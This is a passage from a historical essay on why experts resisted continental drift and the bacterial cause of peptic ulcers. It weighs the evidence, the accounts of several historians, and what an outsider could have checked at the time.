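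Wegener (1920), in *Die Entstehung der Kontinente und Ozeane* (*The Origin of Continents and Oceans*), used figures to show that a cooling, shrinking Earth could not account for its mountains. He started from the Swiss geologist Albert Heim's estimate that the Alps, now about 150 kilometres wide, began as a strip of crust 600 to 1,200 kilometres wide. A loss of 1,200 kilometres is 3% of the Earth's circumference, so the radius would also have had to shrink by 3%. Rock and metal contract by about 0.0000125 of their length for each degree of cooling, and 0.03 ÷ 0.0000125 = 2,400. The Earth would therefore have had to cool by 2,400°C to make one recent generation of mountains, and there were many older ones to explain.

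Isostasy also ruled out Suess's sunken continent. Wegener compared the crust to a piece of wood in water, which sinks lower under a load and rises again when the load is removed. Ice pushed central Scandinavia down by at least 250 metres, and the land is still rising by about a metre a century. But a continent made of lighter rock than the ocean floor would not sink to the bottom, just as wood does not. Fossil experts therefore had good evidence that land had once joined Africa to South America, while gravity experts had good evidence that no such land could have disappeared.

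### Wegener's evidence

By his own account, reprinted in Today in Science History's *Alfred L. Wegener Quotes*, Wegener noticed in 1910 how well the coasts of the Atlantic match on a world map, but dismissed the thought as improbable. A year later he happened on a report about fossils that seemed to require a land bridge between Brazil and Africa. He published his theory in 1912, turned it into a book in 1915, and revised it three times before he died on an expedition to Greenland in 1930.

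Besides the coasts and fossils, Wegener cited matching rocks as evidence. A belt of folded mountains runs across the Cape region of South Africa, and another of similar age and structure lies near Buenos Aires. The two line up if the continents are pushed together.

The evidence from past climates was better still. About 300 million years ago, ice sheets covered parts of South Africa, India, Australia and South America, some of which are now in the tropics. *Fixists vs. Mobilists in the Geology Contest of the Century, 1844-1969*, by the geologist Allan Krill (2011), describes how Alexander du Toit, South Africa's leading geologist, used this evidence in 1921. Scratches in South African rock show that the ice flowed south, away from the equator, and that some of it came from the north-east, where there is now no land. Du Toit plotted the glacial deposits on a map with the continents joined,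 following Wegener. The scattered patches formed one ice cap of reasonable size, with ice flowing outwards from the middle. With the continents in these positions, the forests that formed the main northern coalfields would have grown in the tropics.

### Wegener's mistakes

Wegener suggested two forces that could move the continents. One comes from the Earth's rotation, which gives a floating block a slight push towards the equator. The other is the drag of the tides, which he thought would pull the continents westward. In 1924 Harold Jeffreys, a British mathematical geophysicist, convinced most geologists that both forces were far too weak, and modern geologists agree. According to Krill, the tidal drag lengthens the day by only about a second every 50,000 years.

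Wegener had partly prepared for this. In 1920 he called his account of the forces a first, tentative attempt. He wrote that if observations showed the continents had moved, we would have to accept it whether or not we could explain it. That reasoning is sound, but it makes the case for drift depend on the observations, and one of those he valued most was wrong.

Wegener estimated how fast the continents should be moving by dividing the distance between them by the time since they separated. These are some of his results.

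| Places | Distance now | Time since separation | Expected speed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Greenland and Scotland | 1,780 km | 50,000 to 100,000 years | 18 to 36 m |
| Newfoundland and Ireland | 2,410 km | 1 million years | 2.4 m |
| India and Madagascar | 5,110 km | 10 million years | 0.5 m |
| Brazil and Cameroon | 4,880 km | 20 million years | 0.24 m |

The plates that carry the continents move at 3 to 10 centimetres a year on average. Wegener's estimates were several times too high for the South Atlantic and several hundred times too high for Greenland.

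Wegener thought measurements had confirmed the Greenland figure. Expeditions had used the Moon to find the longitude of north-east Greenland in 1823, 1870 and 1907. J. P. Koch, who made the last observations, calculated that Greenland had moved 420 metres west in the first interval, or 9 metres a year, and 1,190 metres in the second, or 32 metres a year. The mean errors of the three measurements were about 124, 124 and 256 metres. Wegener concluded that the movement was too large to be an error and that the importance of the result could hardly be exaggerated.

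But the mean error measured only how closely one expedition's readings agreed with each other, so it would miss anything that threw them all off by the same amount. At the speed of a fast-moving modern plate, Greenland would have moved about 8 metres in those 84 years. The measured movement was 1,610 metres, so almost all of it was error.

Another measurement might have made Wegener more careful. In his first edition he had calculated from telegraph timings that Europe and North America were separating by 4 metres a year. Galle showed that he had combined the measurements wrongly. Better timings from 1872, 1892 and 1914 showed a total change of 0.023 seconds, or about 7 metres in 42 years. Wegener conceded that this was too small to be certain of.

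Krill traces Wegener's worst number, his date for Greenland's separation, to his trust in a poll of experts. Theodor Arldt had collected the opinions of 20 specialists on which land bridges had existed in which periods, and counted the votes. Wegener used the majorities to date the separation of the continents. This worked reasonably well for the southern continents. The specialists disagreed about the North Atlantic, and many thought the bridge there had lasted into the recent ice ages, so Wegener decided that the ocean had opened since then. *Nature* reported on a lively debate about his theory at a British Association meeting in Hull, where almost the only point of agreement was that the North Atlantic could not be so young.

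### What Wegener said the experts were doing wrong

Wegener's most useful criticism was of an assumption about the Earth that both camps shared, that continents do not move sideways. One camp reasoned that land had once joined Africa to South America and must since have sunk. The other reasoned that continents cannot sink, so the ocean must always have been there. Both arguments fail without the assumption, but the evidence behind them still holds. Wegener wrote in 1929 that his theory satisfied "all the legitimate demands" of both sides. In his account, the land connections were real because the continents had touched, and the total areas of continent and of deep ocean had stayed the same although the individual oceans had changed.

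In *The Origin of Continents and Oceans*, Wegener also explained why the experts had missed this. On the fifth page of the fourth edition's English translation, he calls it a strange fact that "totally opposing conclusions are drawn about prehistoric conditions on our planet", depending on whether one starts from biology or from geophysics. Elsewhere he complained that scientists did not sufficiently understand that all the earth sciences had to contribute evidence. LibreTexts' *Alfred Lothar Wegener* credits him as one of the first to recognize this. He had made a similar point in the third edition, where he wrote that specialists disagree about land bridges because each "tends to generalize the results of his own particular field".

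Wegener's charge that specialists neglected evidence from other fields is easier to check than Semmelweis's charge of murder, because anyone can see whether a fossil expert has dealt with the gravity measurements. Wegener gave examples in 1920. A geologist named Diener had objected that pushing North America up against Europe would tear it away from Asia at the Bering Strait. It looks that way on a flat map, but on a globe North America swings round a point near Alaska and the gap hardly changes. Wegener wrote that critics of his first edition had suffered from not using a globe, and that the dispute over measurements of gravity at sea had confused geologists who couldn't follow the mathematics.

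By 1929 he had less patience. He wrote, without offering anything an outsider could check, that what anyone could see needed no support from other people's opinions, and that nobody could help a person who did not want to see it.

His theory about specialists doesn't explain why opinion on drift varied by region. There were narrow specialists in every country, but according to Krill, drift was received far better by geologists in continental Europe and the southern hemisphere than by those in Britain and North America. The historians mostly try to explain that difference.

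### Whether the trouble was the missing mechanism

Oreskes disputes the usual explanation that geologists rejected drift because nobody could say what moved the continents, writing that "this explanation is false". A serious international debate in the 1920s produced several candidate mechanisms. Reginald Daly of Harvard suggested that continents slide downhill over a glassy layer. John Joly, an Irish geologist, thought that radioactive heat periodically melts the rock under the continents, so that weak forces can then move them. Geophysicists objected that earthquake waves travel through the Earth as they would through a rigid solid.

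Arthur Holmes, a British geologist and an authority on radioactivity and the age of the Earth, had the best answer. Rock can be rigid under the sudden shock of an earthquake and still flow under a push that lasts millions of years. He proposed that radioactive heat keeps the rock beneath the crust slowly circulating. Hot rock rises under the mid-ocean ridges, spreads sideways, and sinks at the deep ocean trenches, carrying the continents along like a conveyor belt.

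Holmes supported this with a calculation in his full paper of 1931. He assumed the deep rock produces only 1/700 as much heat as basalt, a figure he thought was almost certainly too low. Even so, it would produce more than 20 times the heat that volcanoes carry away. To get rid of 200 million years' worth of this heat, a third of the ocean floor would have to sink and new floor would have to form behind the moving continents. Geologists now think the whole ocean floor renews itself in roughly 200 million years. Holmes's currents moved at about 5 centimetres a year, which is within the modern range.

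The most influential American scientists knew of the idea early. In 1927 Holmes offered to write a paper on it for Charles Schuchert of Yale, an editor of the *American Journal of Science*, but Schuchert declined. His colleague Chester Longwell wrote to Holmes that old lands could have sunk without sideways movement. Holmes answered that he could see no alternative to drift, and that he had come to this view "from a position of strong prejudice against such processes".

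Oreskes writes that Holmes's papers were widely read and cited, and that many geologists thought he had found the cause of drift. Krill, however, writes that the full version came out in the transactions of a Glasgow society and that most North American geologists never saw it. If Krill is right, the lack of a mechanism might still have mattered to ordinary American geologists, but it can't explain the views of Schuchert and Longwell.

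Better evidence for Oreskes comes from what the opponents of drift accepted about mountains. In 1928 Schuchert accepted an estimate that folding had narrowed the mountain region of central Asia from 3,600 miles to 1,845. He concluded that "the continents do actually move extensively", though very slowly, and still rejected Wegener. Longwell taught students that the Alps had lost well over 100 miles of width, and called the cause "one of the great mysteries of science". In his 1934 textbook, Bailey Willis of Stanford, another leading opponent, discussed the great sheets of rock that had slid over one another in the Alps. He quoted Heim's argument, almost identical to Wegener's of 1920, that the facts left no choice even though nobody could picture the mechanics.

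Geologists can walk along the folds of the Alps, while Wegener had to infer a movement across an ocean. That is a fair distinction, but it concerns the strength of the observations, not the lack of a mechanism.

### The American reaction

Oreskes attributes the hostility in the United States to three commitments American geologists already had. One was to the method of the Chicago geologist T. C. Chamberlin, who taught that a good scientist weighs the observations against several hypotheses at once. American geologists associated this method with democracy, and thought Wegener had chosen his theory first and looked for evidence afterwards. Several contributors to a 1928 American volume on drift made this complaint. Willis said Wegener's book seemed to be written by "an advocate rather than by an impartial investigator".

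The charge was not altogether fair. In the same volume Wegener listed reports of ancient glaciers near Boston and in Oklahoma, Kansas and Colorado, and said that any of them, if genuine, would flatly contradict him. His map put those places near the equator at the time. Advocates seldom volunteer the best evidence against their own case. Krill reports that later work found no glaciers of that age in any of those places. But Wegener had written in 1920 that he saw no remaining doubt that his theory was basically right, and a follower of Chamberlin could reasonably object to that.

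American geologists were also committed to a particular model of isostasy. John Henry Pratt had proposed that mountains stand high because the rock beneath them is less dense, and George Airy that the crust beneath them is thicker. The American surveyors John Hayford and William Bowie used Pratt's model. To simplify their calculations, they assumed that the balance is complete at the same depth everywhere, and they predicted the effects of isostasy across the United States very accurately. Geologists took this first as proof that the crust floats, and later as proof of Pratt's model. That model conflicted with drift, because colliding continents would squeeze the crust and thicken it in places. The Americans kept Pratt's model and rejected drift, treating as fact what had started as a convenient assumption.

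The remaining commitment was to uniformitarianism, the principle that the present is the key to the past. Geologists inferred ancient climates from fossils by assuming that tropical latitudes had tropical animals then as now. If continents move, the arrangement of land and sea can change the climate at a given latitude, so present conditions are no longer a sure guide to past ones. Oreskes writes that many geologists thought this principle made their subject a science and feared that drift would undermine it.

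All this makes American distaste for drift easier to understand, but British geologists, who had not been trained by Chamberlin, were often hostile too, and Daly supported drift while holding a chair at Harvard. Krill's simpler explanation applies to both sides of the North Atlantic. The theory was weakest in the region nearest to geologists in Boston and London, because that is where the coasts fit least obviously and where Wegener had made his worst mistake about dates.

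*American Intransigence* (2007) places more of the blame for the final rejection of Wegener's theory on a few powerful "mandarins" of the profession who would not listen to foreigners. It argues that the 1926 New York symposium, which historians usually say turned American geologists against Wegener, mattered little compared with the 1928 volume that only purported to contain the symposium's papers. It says the last blow came in 1932 from a pair of coordinated articles by Willis and Schuchert.

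In those articles, Willis and Schuchert explained the fossils by proposing, instead of a sunken continent, narrow strips of land like the Isthmus of Panama that had risen from the sea and later subsided. Such strips might be small enough to be consistent with isostasy. Willis began from what he called a fundamental thesis, that continents and ocean basins are permanent. Since fossils showed that animals had crossed the South Atlantic, he concluded that there must have been an isthmus. Oreskes points out that there was no evidence for these links except the fossils they were meant to explain. The links were still widely accepted, and drift lost one of its main arguments.

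Willis made one real objection, which he took from the geologist Arthur Coleman. If the southern continents had formed one mass, its interior would have been too dry for the snow that an ice sheet needs. But Willis drew India's ice as two narrow strips, although Coleman, who also opposed drift, had reported that the ice carried boulders 750 miles.

Krill goes further and says he has no doubt that Willis knew drift was basically correct and chose to deny it. His main evidence is that Willis's textbook never discusses what squeezes mountains together, which is thin support for a charge of dishonesty. Krill writes in his preface that he suspected a cover-up, searched the literature, and "found what I was looking for". The documents do show that Schuchert proposed the joint effort to Willis, and that the two men, though both opposed to drift, disagreed so much about land bridges that each disclaimed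 responsibility for the other's article.

In 1937 du Toit published *Our Wandering Continents*, a synthesis of the geological evidence, but it had little effect in North America. A reviewer in The Scientist's *A Geologist Way Ahead of His Time* says the book effectively proved drift while most geoscientists remained unaware of the work. Most of du Toit's evidence has held up, but "proved" is too strong. Geologists could still explain the fossils by isthmuses that had once connected the continents, and nothing known about the ocean floor in 1937 ruled these out.

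### The evidence that settled the matter

New evidence came from physicists studying the Earth's magnetic field. Some rocks become magnetised in the direction of the field when they form, and keep that direction. In the 1950s two British groups, one under P. M. S. Blackett in London and one under S. K. Runcorn at Cambridge and later Newcastle, found that the magnetism of old rocks pointed to places far from the present magnetic poles. Either the continents or the poles had moved. Most geophysicists at first favoured the explanation that the poles had moved. But if only the poles had moved, the rocks of every continent would record the same track, and by the late 1950s the results from India and Australia indicated that the continents had moved.

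These results led the American geologist Harry Hess to revive Holmes's idea in the early 1960s. Hess proposed that currents in the mantle, the thick layer of rock below the crust, pull the ocean floor apart at the ridges and drag it down at the trenches. Robert Dietz named the process sea-floor spreading. Hess had thought the ocean crust was mantle rock altered by water, but Dietz said it was lava, which later samples confirmed.

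Meanwhile geophysicists had shown that the Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time, swapping north and south. In 1963 Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews in Britain, and independently Lawrence Morley in Canada, reasoned that if new ocean floor forms at a ridge and moves away on both sides while the field keeps reversing, the floor should have magnetic stripes parallel to the ridge, alternately normal and reversed. If the floor were old and fixed, there would be no reason to expect this pattern.

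The data to test this largely existed already, because the US Navy had paid for surveys of the sea floor since the Second World War. The surveys had military purposes, so most of the measurements were made independently of the dispute about continents. Maurice Ewing's group at the Lamont observatory near New York first argued that the magnetic data were unreliable and did not match the prediction. By 1966 the stripes had been confirmed, and Ewing's group changed its mind in 1966 and 1967. In 1967 and 1968 Jason Morgan at Princeton, and Daniel McKenzie and Robert Parker at the Scripps Institution in California, worked out the movements as rotations of rigid plates on a sphere. This was plate tectonics, which by the early 1970s was the unifying theory of the earth sciences.

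Jeffreys and others still rejected drift at a Royal Society symposium in 1964, and in 1972 Paul Wesson published a list of 74 objections. Pellegrini (2019), in *Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate*, uses such cases to argue that evidence alone did not end the controversy. He describes a centuries-old competition between fixists, who expect the world to keep its basic structure, and mobilists, who expect it to change. The geographer Abraham Ortelius had suggested as early as 1596 that America was torn away from Europe and Africa, but scholars ignored him. In Pellegrini's account, mobilism won because mobilists gained university posts and trained the next generation, in a culture already used to thinking in terms of change because of evolution.

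Weber and Šešelja (2020), in *In Defence of Rationalist Accounts of the Continental Drift Debate*, replied that geologists had good reasons both for rejecting Wegener's theory and for accepting Hess's. Wegener proposed that two weak forces pushed the continents through the ocean floor, which accepted physics made implausible. Hess's theory avoided this problem because its continents ride on the moving floor. On this view, geologists accepted a different and better theory rather than Wegener's, though it shares his claims that the continents were once united, broke apart, and still move.

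Pellegrini replied that Weber and Šešelja had deduced the geologists' reasons from the merits of the theories without looking at how geologists behaved. He complained that they had ignored a 1970s survey of American geologists, in which 22% had accepted drift before 1961 and about 87% had by 1977. He stresses that acceptance had little to do with how well geologists knew the new literature, but his descriptions of this result differ. In 2019 he wrote that recent converts and firm opponents were equally unaware of the literature, while in his reply he wrote that they were equally well versed in it. He also reported in 2019 that the geologists who knew the modern evidence best had accepted the theory before 1970, which is what Weber and Šešelja would expect.

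The link with evolution is doubtful too. Schuchert's 1933 textbook treats the evolution of life as half its subject, yet he never accepted continental drift. A slow change of culture also can't explain why Ewing's group reversed its position within about a year after the magnetic stripes were confirmed. Pellegrini (2023) continued the argument in *We are All Rationalists, but it is not Enough*. His argument is stronger for the thousands of geologists who never examined a magnetic survey and must have followed colleagues they trusted.

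Weber and Šešelja make a good case that it was rational to reject the forces Wegener proposed. It doesn't follow that it was rational to reject the idea that continents moved, especially after Holmes showed in 1931 that there was a possible cause. The reasonable position was to leave the question open, as the geologists generally did when the Royal Society of South Africa discussed Wegener's theory in about 1923.

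### What an outsider could have seen

The Canadian geophysicist J. Tuzo Wilson recalled, in an account reprinted by Today in Science History, that by 1950 all the geologists in South Africa followed Wegener and du Toit and were anxious to correct him. He resisted continental drift for another nine years. In 1950, whether a layman heard that drift was established or discredited depended on whether he asked a geologist in South Africa or the United States.

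If experts in two countries have access to the same journals but reach opposite conclusions, something besides the shared evidence is determining the answer in at least one country. An outsider can notice this without knowing any geology. The disagreement should lower anyone's confidence in their own country's consensus, since an American geologist's opinion partly reflected where he had trained. But it does not show which country is wrong, because South African geologists had also trained one another and had reason to be proud of du Toit.

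To judge between the groups, an outsider had to ask what evidence each had seen. Southern geologists worked among the ice deposits and fold belts that the theory connected. Alpine geologists had already accepted that rock could move sideways for hundreds of kilometres. Americans worked on a continent with mountains along its edges, as Dana's theory required. Wegener's complaint about specialists who generalise from their own field also applies to whole countries. These differences gave some reason to favour the South Africans, who knew the most puzzling evidence at first hand, though Americans could say they had the best gravity measurements.

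The national split was also a much weaker sign early on. In the 1920s the South Africans were undecided and the British were divided, and the contrast became stark only later. Doctors had split in a similar way over childbed fever, with many in Britain accepting contagion while Vienna's medical establishment did not. But both cases were picked because the dissenters won, so they can't show how often such a split means that the local consensus is wrong. Some disagreement is also manufactured. *The Devil is in the (historical) details*, a critique of a philosopher's use of the drift case, points out that people have used dissent as a political tool against the evidence that tobacco causes cancer. A split that follows national borders and isn't funded by an interested party is more informative, but it is mainly a reason to investigate.

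Wegener published his account of the experts' error decades before the question was settled. He correctly identified it as the assumption that continents do not move sideways. His remarks about specialists were incomplete, because they left out American geologists' attachment to Pratt's model and Chamberlin's method. Willis and others openly objected to Wegener's method in 1928, but it was historians who recognized how important those objections were.

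An outsider could have checked parts of Wegener's case, but the results would not have settled the question. Anyone could test the fit of the coasts on a globe or repeat the sum about the Alps. The sum, however, only refuted the theory of a shrinking Earth, which Wegener said in 1920 that most geologists no longer believed, and refuting that theory did not show that continents move. No one could test the crucial assumption directly before the magnetic work of the 1950s. A physicist who checked the forces Wegener proposed would have found that Jeffreys was right. The test that Wegener had singled out as decisive in 1915, a change in the longitude difference across the Atlantic, would also have gone against him, because the continents moved only centimetres a year, too little for the instruments of his time to detect.

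## Bacteria and stomach ulcers, 1940s to 1994

Anyone with a microscope and the right stain could see the bacterium behind most stomach ulcers, which made it much easier to observe than the movement of continents. Two American doctors reported spiral bacteria in human stomachs in 1940. Yet for another half-century doctors treated ulcers by reducing stomach acid, which relieved most patients but cured few.

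Peptic ulcers are open sores in the lining of the stomach (gastric ulcers) or the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine (duodenal ulcers). They are painful, and some bleed or burst. At the height of the twentieth-century epidemic, about one person in ten in developed countries had them, according to PLOS Blogs' *Pylori Story #4*, and surgeons removed part or all of the stomach from about one in ten of those patients.

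### Two theories and the wrong stain

In the early twentieth century, doctors mainly attributed ulcers either to the stomach's own acid eating into its lining or to bacteria. In 1910 Karl Schwarz summed up the acid explanation in a saying that doctors repeated for decades, "no acid, no ulcer".

*Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) describes how the bacterial hypothesis suffered because researchers repeatedly blamed the wrong bacteria. In the 1900s a researcher named Turck blamed a common gut bacterium, but others could not reproduce his findings. In 1915 Edward Rosenow blamed streptococci, which he thought travelled in the blood from infected teeth and tonsils to the stomach, so his remedy was to remove the teeth and tonsils. Later researchers could not reproduce his results either, and it became obvious that nobody could remove every possible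 source of infection from a patient.

Meanwhile the case for acid grew stronger. The surgeon Lester Dragstedt showed that strong acid was enough to cause ulcers, and in 1943 he and a colleague introduced vagotomy, an operation that cuts the nerve controlling the stomach's acid. It worked, and it remained the most reliable treatment until the late 1970s. Other doctors proposed psychological causes and described an "ulcer type" of person. When stomach complaints spread among soldiers in the Second World War, British doctors began to speak of the "war ulcer".

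By 1950 many specialists thought that ulcers had several causes at once. Two of them, Sullivan and McKell, expressed this as a ratio of the sum of everything that promotes ulcers, such as acid, personality, emotional strain and heredity, to the patient's resistance. They did not list bacteria. The formula fits every patient, because a doctor who finds an ulcer and ordinary acid levels can always conclude that resistance was low. Semmelweis had protected his single-cause theory of childbed fever in a similar way, by writing the cause into the definition of the disease.

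In 1940 two doctors, Stone Freedberg and Louis Barron, reported spiral bacteria in the stomach. Their study was small, and they wrote that they had no evidence the bacteria did any harm. In 1954 Eddy Palmer, a leading American gastroenterologist, looked for the same bacteria in stomach tissue from 1,180 people, about a fifth of them healthy and the rest with digestive complaints, and found none.

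Palmer had stained his samples with hematoxylin and eosin, dyes that show tissue structure very well but spiral bacteria badly. Silver stain turns the bacteria black, and researchers routinely used it to study syphilis, another disease with a spiral bacterium. Freedberg and Barron had stressed the importance of silver stain in a paper that Palmer cited. Šešelja and Straßer, in *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease*, conclude that Palmer's result had far more weight with later readers than its method deserved.

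Barry Marshall, the Australian doctor who later did most to prove Palmer wrong, told Walker in a 2025 interview, *The Discovery of The Bacterium Behind 5% of All Cancers*, that someone in Palmer's laboratory must have cheated or never looked properly. He offered no evidence for this and said that Palmer had died before he could ask him. The stain explains most of the failure without any dishonesty, but it may not explain all of it, since the pathologist who rediscovered the bacteria in 1979 noticed them before he asked for a silver stain.

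### Whether Palmer killed the hypothesis

For a long time, the standard history was that doctors studied both acid and bacteria as possible causes of ulcers until Palmer's paper stopped research on bacteria for thirty years. Philosophers built computer models based on this history to show how one misleading result that reaches everyone can send a whole field in the wrong direction.

Radomski and colleagues tested the story by counting words in English-language papers on the causes of peptic ulcer from 1943 to 1953, the decade before Palmer's study. They found 184 papers and could use 162. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, three of them just in a list, while 145 contained the letters "acid". In a broader search of all papers on peptic ulcer from those years, they found 10 that mentioned bacteria, most of them about something else, and 234 that mentioned vagotomy.

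About seven in ten of the papers in the sample came from the United States, and the search left out everything in German or Japanese. Software had assigned the subject labels for nearly half of the papers, so the search may have missed a few relevant ones, but a few more would not close the gap between 4 and 145. The field had already dropped this line of research, so Palmer could hardly have persuaded it to do so. He may still have discouraged people who would otherwise have taken it up again, but a count of papers from before 1954 can't show whether he did.

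Šešelja and Straßer argue that the bacterial hypothesis deserved more work in the 1950s, even after Palmer's study. Its supporters could have answered the main objections with what was then known. Palmer had used a poor stain. Some bacteria withstand more acid than others, so stomach acid did not rule them all out. There were also experiments left to do. In the late 1950s Charles Lieber and his colleague Lefèvre found that an antibiotic stopped the production of ammonia in the stomach, which suggested that bacteria produced it. Marshall told Walker that Lieber and Lefèvre drew this conclusion and moved on to other things.

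Saying that a hypothesis deserved work does not mean that doctors of the time should have believed it. The word count makes the neglect look worse in one respect. If Palmer had persuaded everyone, each doctor could at least have pointed to a large study, but most of the field had stopped considering bacteria without having one to point to.

### What Warren and Marshall found

In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist at the Royal Perth Hospital in Western Australia, noticed bacteria coating the inflamed stomach lining in a sample from a man who had indigestion but no ulcer. Thagard (1997), in *Ulcers and Bacteria I*, attributes this to luck, since Warren was not looking for the cause of anything and happened to be using enough magnification. Warren asked for a silver stain, which made the bacteria much clearer. Over the next two years he found them in many more samples, usually from patients with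 gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining.

Marshall, a trainee who needed a research project, joined him in 1981. Their first 34 attempts to grow the bacteria failed. The laboratory staff treated the samples like throat swabs and threw out any culture that showed nothing after 48 hours. At Easter 1982 the staff were busy with an outbreak of resistant infections in the hospital, and the 35th culture stayed in the incubator for five days. On the Tuesday after the holiday it had small transparent colonies. The species, later named *Helicobacter pylori*, was new to science.

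Warren and Marshall also studied samples from 100 patients who were having their stomachs examined, and judged them without knowing the patients' diagnoses. Van Der Weyden, Armstrong and Gregory (2005), in *The 2005 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine*, report that 65 had gastritis, which was closely associated with the bacteria. All 13 patients with duodenal ulcers carried the bacteria, and so did about four in five of those with gastric ulcers. The bacteria were rare in patients whose ulcers came from anti-inflammatory drugs such as aspirin.

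The finding that all 13 duodenal ulcer patients had the bacteria is stronger evidence if the bacteria are less common in other people. According to Thagard, only patients with gastritis had them, so at most 65 of the 100 patients did. If the bacteria had nothing to do with ulcers and each patient had a 65% chance of carrying them, all 13 would have them in about one such study in 270 (0.65¹³ ≈ 0.0037). But some surveys elsewhere found the bacteria in more than 80% of people. At 80%, the same result would occur in about one study in 18.

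Thomas Lamont, an American gastroenterologist who doubted the theory at first, explained to the Lasker Foundation that he would have gone on to something else if he had found a germ in 84% of his ulcer patients but also in most people without ulcers. He had a point, because most carriers never get an ulcer. *Helicobacter* infects about half of humanity, but ulcers affected only about a tenth of adults in developed countries even at their peak.

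GMWatch's *Nobel for stomach ulcer discovery raises questions* (2005), an article on a campaign website, lists three other explanations for the result that Marshall encountered at an international conference: the bacteria had got into the samples after doctors removed them, they were harmless, or they had settled in stomachs that ulcers had already damaged. Warren had anticipated the last of these and told Marshall to take samples five centimetres away from any ulcer, to avoid its effects. That still left open whether the bacteria caused the gastritis or followed it.

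### From the swallowed culture to the trials

Researchers usually showed that a germ caused a disease by satisfying Koch's postulates, rules from nineteenth-century bacteriology. They had to find the germ in patients, grow it in pure culture, produce the disease by giving the germ to a healthy host, and recover it from that host. Marshall could not get the bacteria to grow in guinea pigs, rabbits or mice. He also tried piglets, but they grew too large for his instruments.

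In mid-1984 Barry Marshall tested the bacteria on himself. After a colleague took a sample of his stomach lining, he swallowed about a billion of them. After five days he had bad breath, felt sick in the mornings and began to vomit. A sample taken on the tenth day showed severe gastritis and large numbers of the bacteria. The symptoms went away by themselves within two weeks, but he took antibiotics because his wife insisted.

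Marshall did not get an ulcer, though people often say he did. Kao (2000) writes in *Barry Marshall, MD, and Robin Warren, MD* that he recorded the formation and cure of his own ulcers. Weintraub (2010) makes the same mistake in the headline *The Doctor Who Drank Infectious Broth, Gave Himself an Ulcer*. The experiment showed that the bacteria can give a healthy man gastritis, but it did not settle whether they cause ulcers. It also raised a puzzle, because the fluid Marshall vomited contained no acid, and duodenal ulcers need acid.

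Experiments on treatment settled the question. By the late 1970s doctors had drugs that reduce stomach acid, such as cimetidine (Tagamet). More than 90% of ulcers healed with these drugs, compared with about 30% with a placebo, but the ulcers usually came back when patients stopped treatment. Marshall had read that ulcers returned less often after treatment with bismuth, an old stomach remedy, than after acid blockers. In 1983 he found that bismuth killed the bacteria in culture. If the bacteria caused ulcers, patients who got rid of them should stay well without further treatment.

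In 1985 Marshall, Warren and their colleagues began a randomised trial in which patients with duodenal ulcers took either bismuth or an acid blocker, with or without an antibiotic. They published the results in 1988. Within a year the ulcer had returned in 84% of the patients who still had the bacteria and in 21% of those who no longer did.

A sceptic could still object that this comparison grouped patients by whether their infection had cleared, not by their randomly assigned treatment, and that patients who clear an infection easily might also heal easily. Two later trials addressed this objection. In 1992 an American group led by David Graham reported on duodenal ulcer patients who had received an acid blocker either alone or with bismuth and two antibiotics. Ulcers returned within a year in 95% of those given the acid blocker alone and 12% of those given the combination. In 1993 an Austrian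 group published a trial in which neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was getting antibiotics, and the corresponding figures were 86% and 8%.

In February 1994 a panel of the US National Institutes of Health concluded that infection with Helicobacter pylori plays an important part in causing peptic ulcers, and it recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients. Warren and Marshall received the Nobel Prize in 2005. Researchers now think the infection causes most ulcers that are not caused by anti-inflammatory drugs. By Thagard's figures, those drugs cause about 35% of gastric ulcers, which is why antibiotics cure a smaller share of gastric ulcers than of duodenal ulcers.

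### What they said the experts had got wrong

Warren and Marshall first described the bacteria in June 1983, in two letters that *The Lancet* printed together. Warren wrote that doctors should stop regarding the stomach as sterile. He suggested that the bacteria survive because they live against the stomach wall, under a layer of mucus, where the acid is much weaker. He had identified a false background assumption and explained why it had seemed safe, since the acid in the middle of the stomach does kill most bacteria.

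In his letter, Marshall raised a sceptic's question about the bacteria, "why have they not been seen before". He answered that doctors had repeatedly seen them, reported them and forgotten them. Freedberg and Barron found them in 1940, but a later search failed to confirm the finding. In England in 1975, Howard Steer and Duncan Colin-Jones found bacteria in most of their gastric ulcer patients, but identified them as a common species that might have contaminated the samples. Radomski and colleagues trace the standard story about Palmer back to Marshall's letter. So by 1983 Warren and Marshall had named two specific errors in print, the beliefs that the stomach is sterile and that the bacteria seen there did not belong there.

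Marshall and Warren were more careful about ulcers, writing in their full paper of June 1984 only that the bacteria "may be an important factor" in causing them.

Accounts that blame money and attitude became prominent later. Writing about the Nobel Prize, Altman (2005), in *Nobel Came After Years of Battling the System*, described opposition from a "medical-industrial complex". He meant the makers of Tagamet, which was on its way to being the first drug with sales of a billion dollars a year, and doctors with an interest in the existing treatments. Walter Peterson, a former sceptic, told the medical news service MedPage Today that Marshall used to call him and his colleagues the "Acid Mafia", according to an article on the Good Morning America website. Marshall may well have said this in the 1980s, but Peterson's remark has no date. In the 2025 interview, Marshall blamed an illusion of knowledge,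 because everybody "knew" that stress caused ulcers.

The charge about drug sales is plausible, since a company that sells a drug for a disease that always returns has no reason to look for a cure, but it doesn't explain why doctors lost interest in bacteria. Pollock (2014), in *From dyspepsia to Helicobacter*, dates the first of the new acid drugs to 1976, and the bacterial hypothesis had been dormant since the 1940s. Commercial interests also helped Marshall once companies had a treatment to sell. He told Walker that research money came from Procter & Gamble, which makes the bismuth remedy Pepto-Bismol. In the 1990s AstraZeneca publicized the discovery because its acid blocker omeprazole worked well in combination with antibiotics. Specialists could gain too, since some patients needed a second examination to check that the bacteria had gone.

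Many doctors believed that stress caused ulcers, but they treated acid, and trials of acid blockers had given them good evidence that it mattered. They were right about acid. Marshall himself explains that people who make little acid seldom get duodenal ulcers even if they are infected, and the standard cure still combines antibiotics with a drug that reduces acid. Schwarz's 1910 saying has survived as a statement that ulcers need acid. The mistake was to think that acid explained why one person got an ulcer and another didn't.

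### How unreasonable the resistance was

Marshall wrote in his Nobel autobiography that critics disbelieved his results "not on the basis of science but because they simply could not be true". Warren told the Nobel organisation by telephone in 2005 that he had carried on because he knew he was right, Time reported. Many popular accounts draw on memories like these when they describe an establishment laughing at two provincial doctors.

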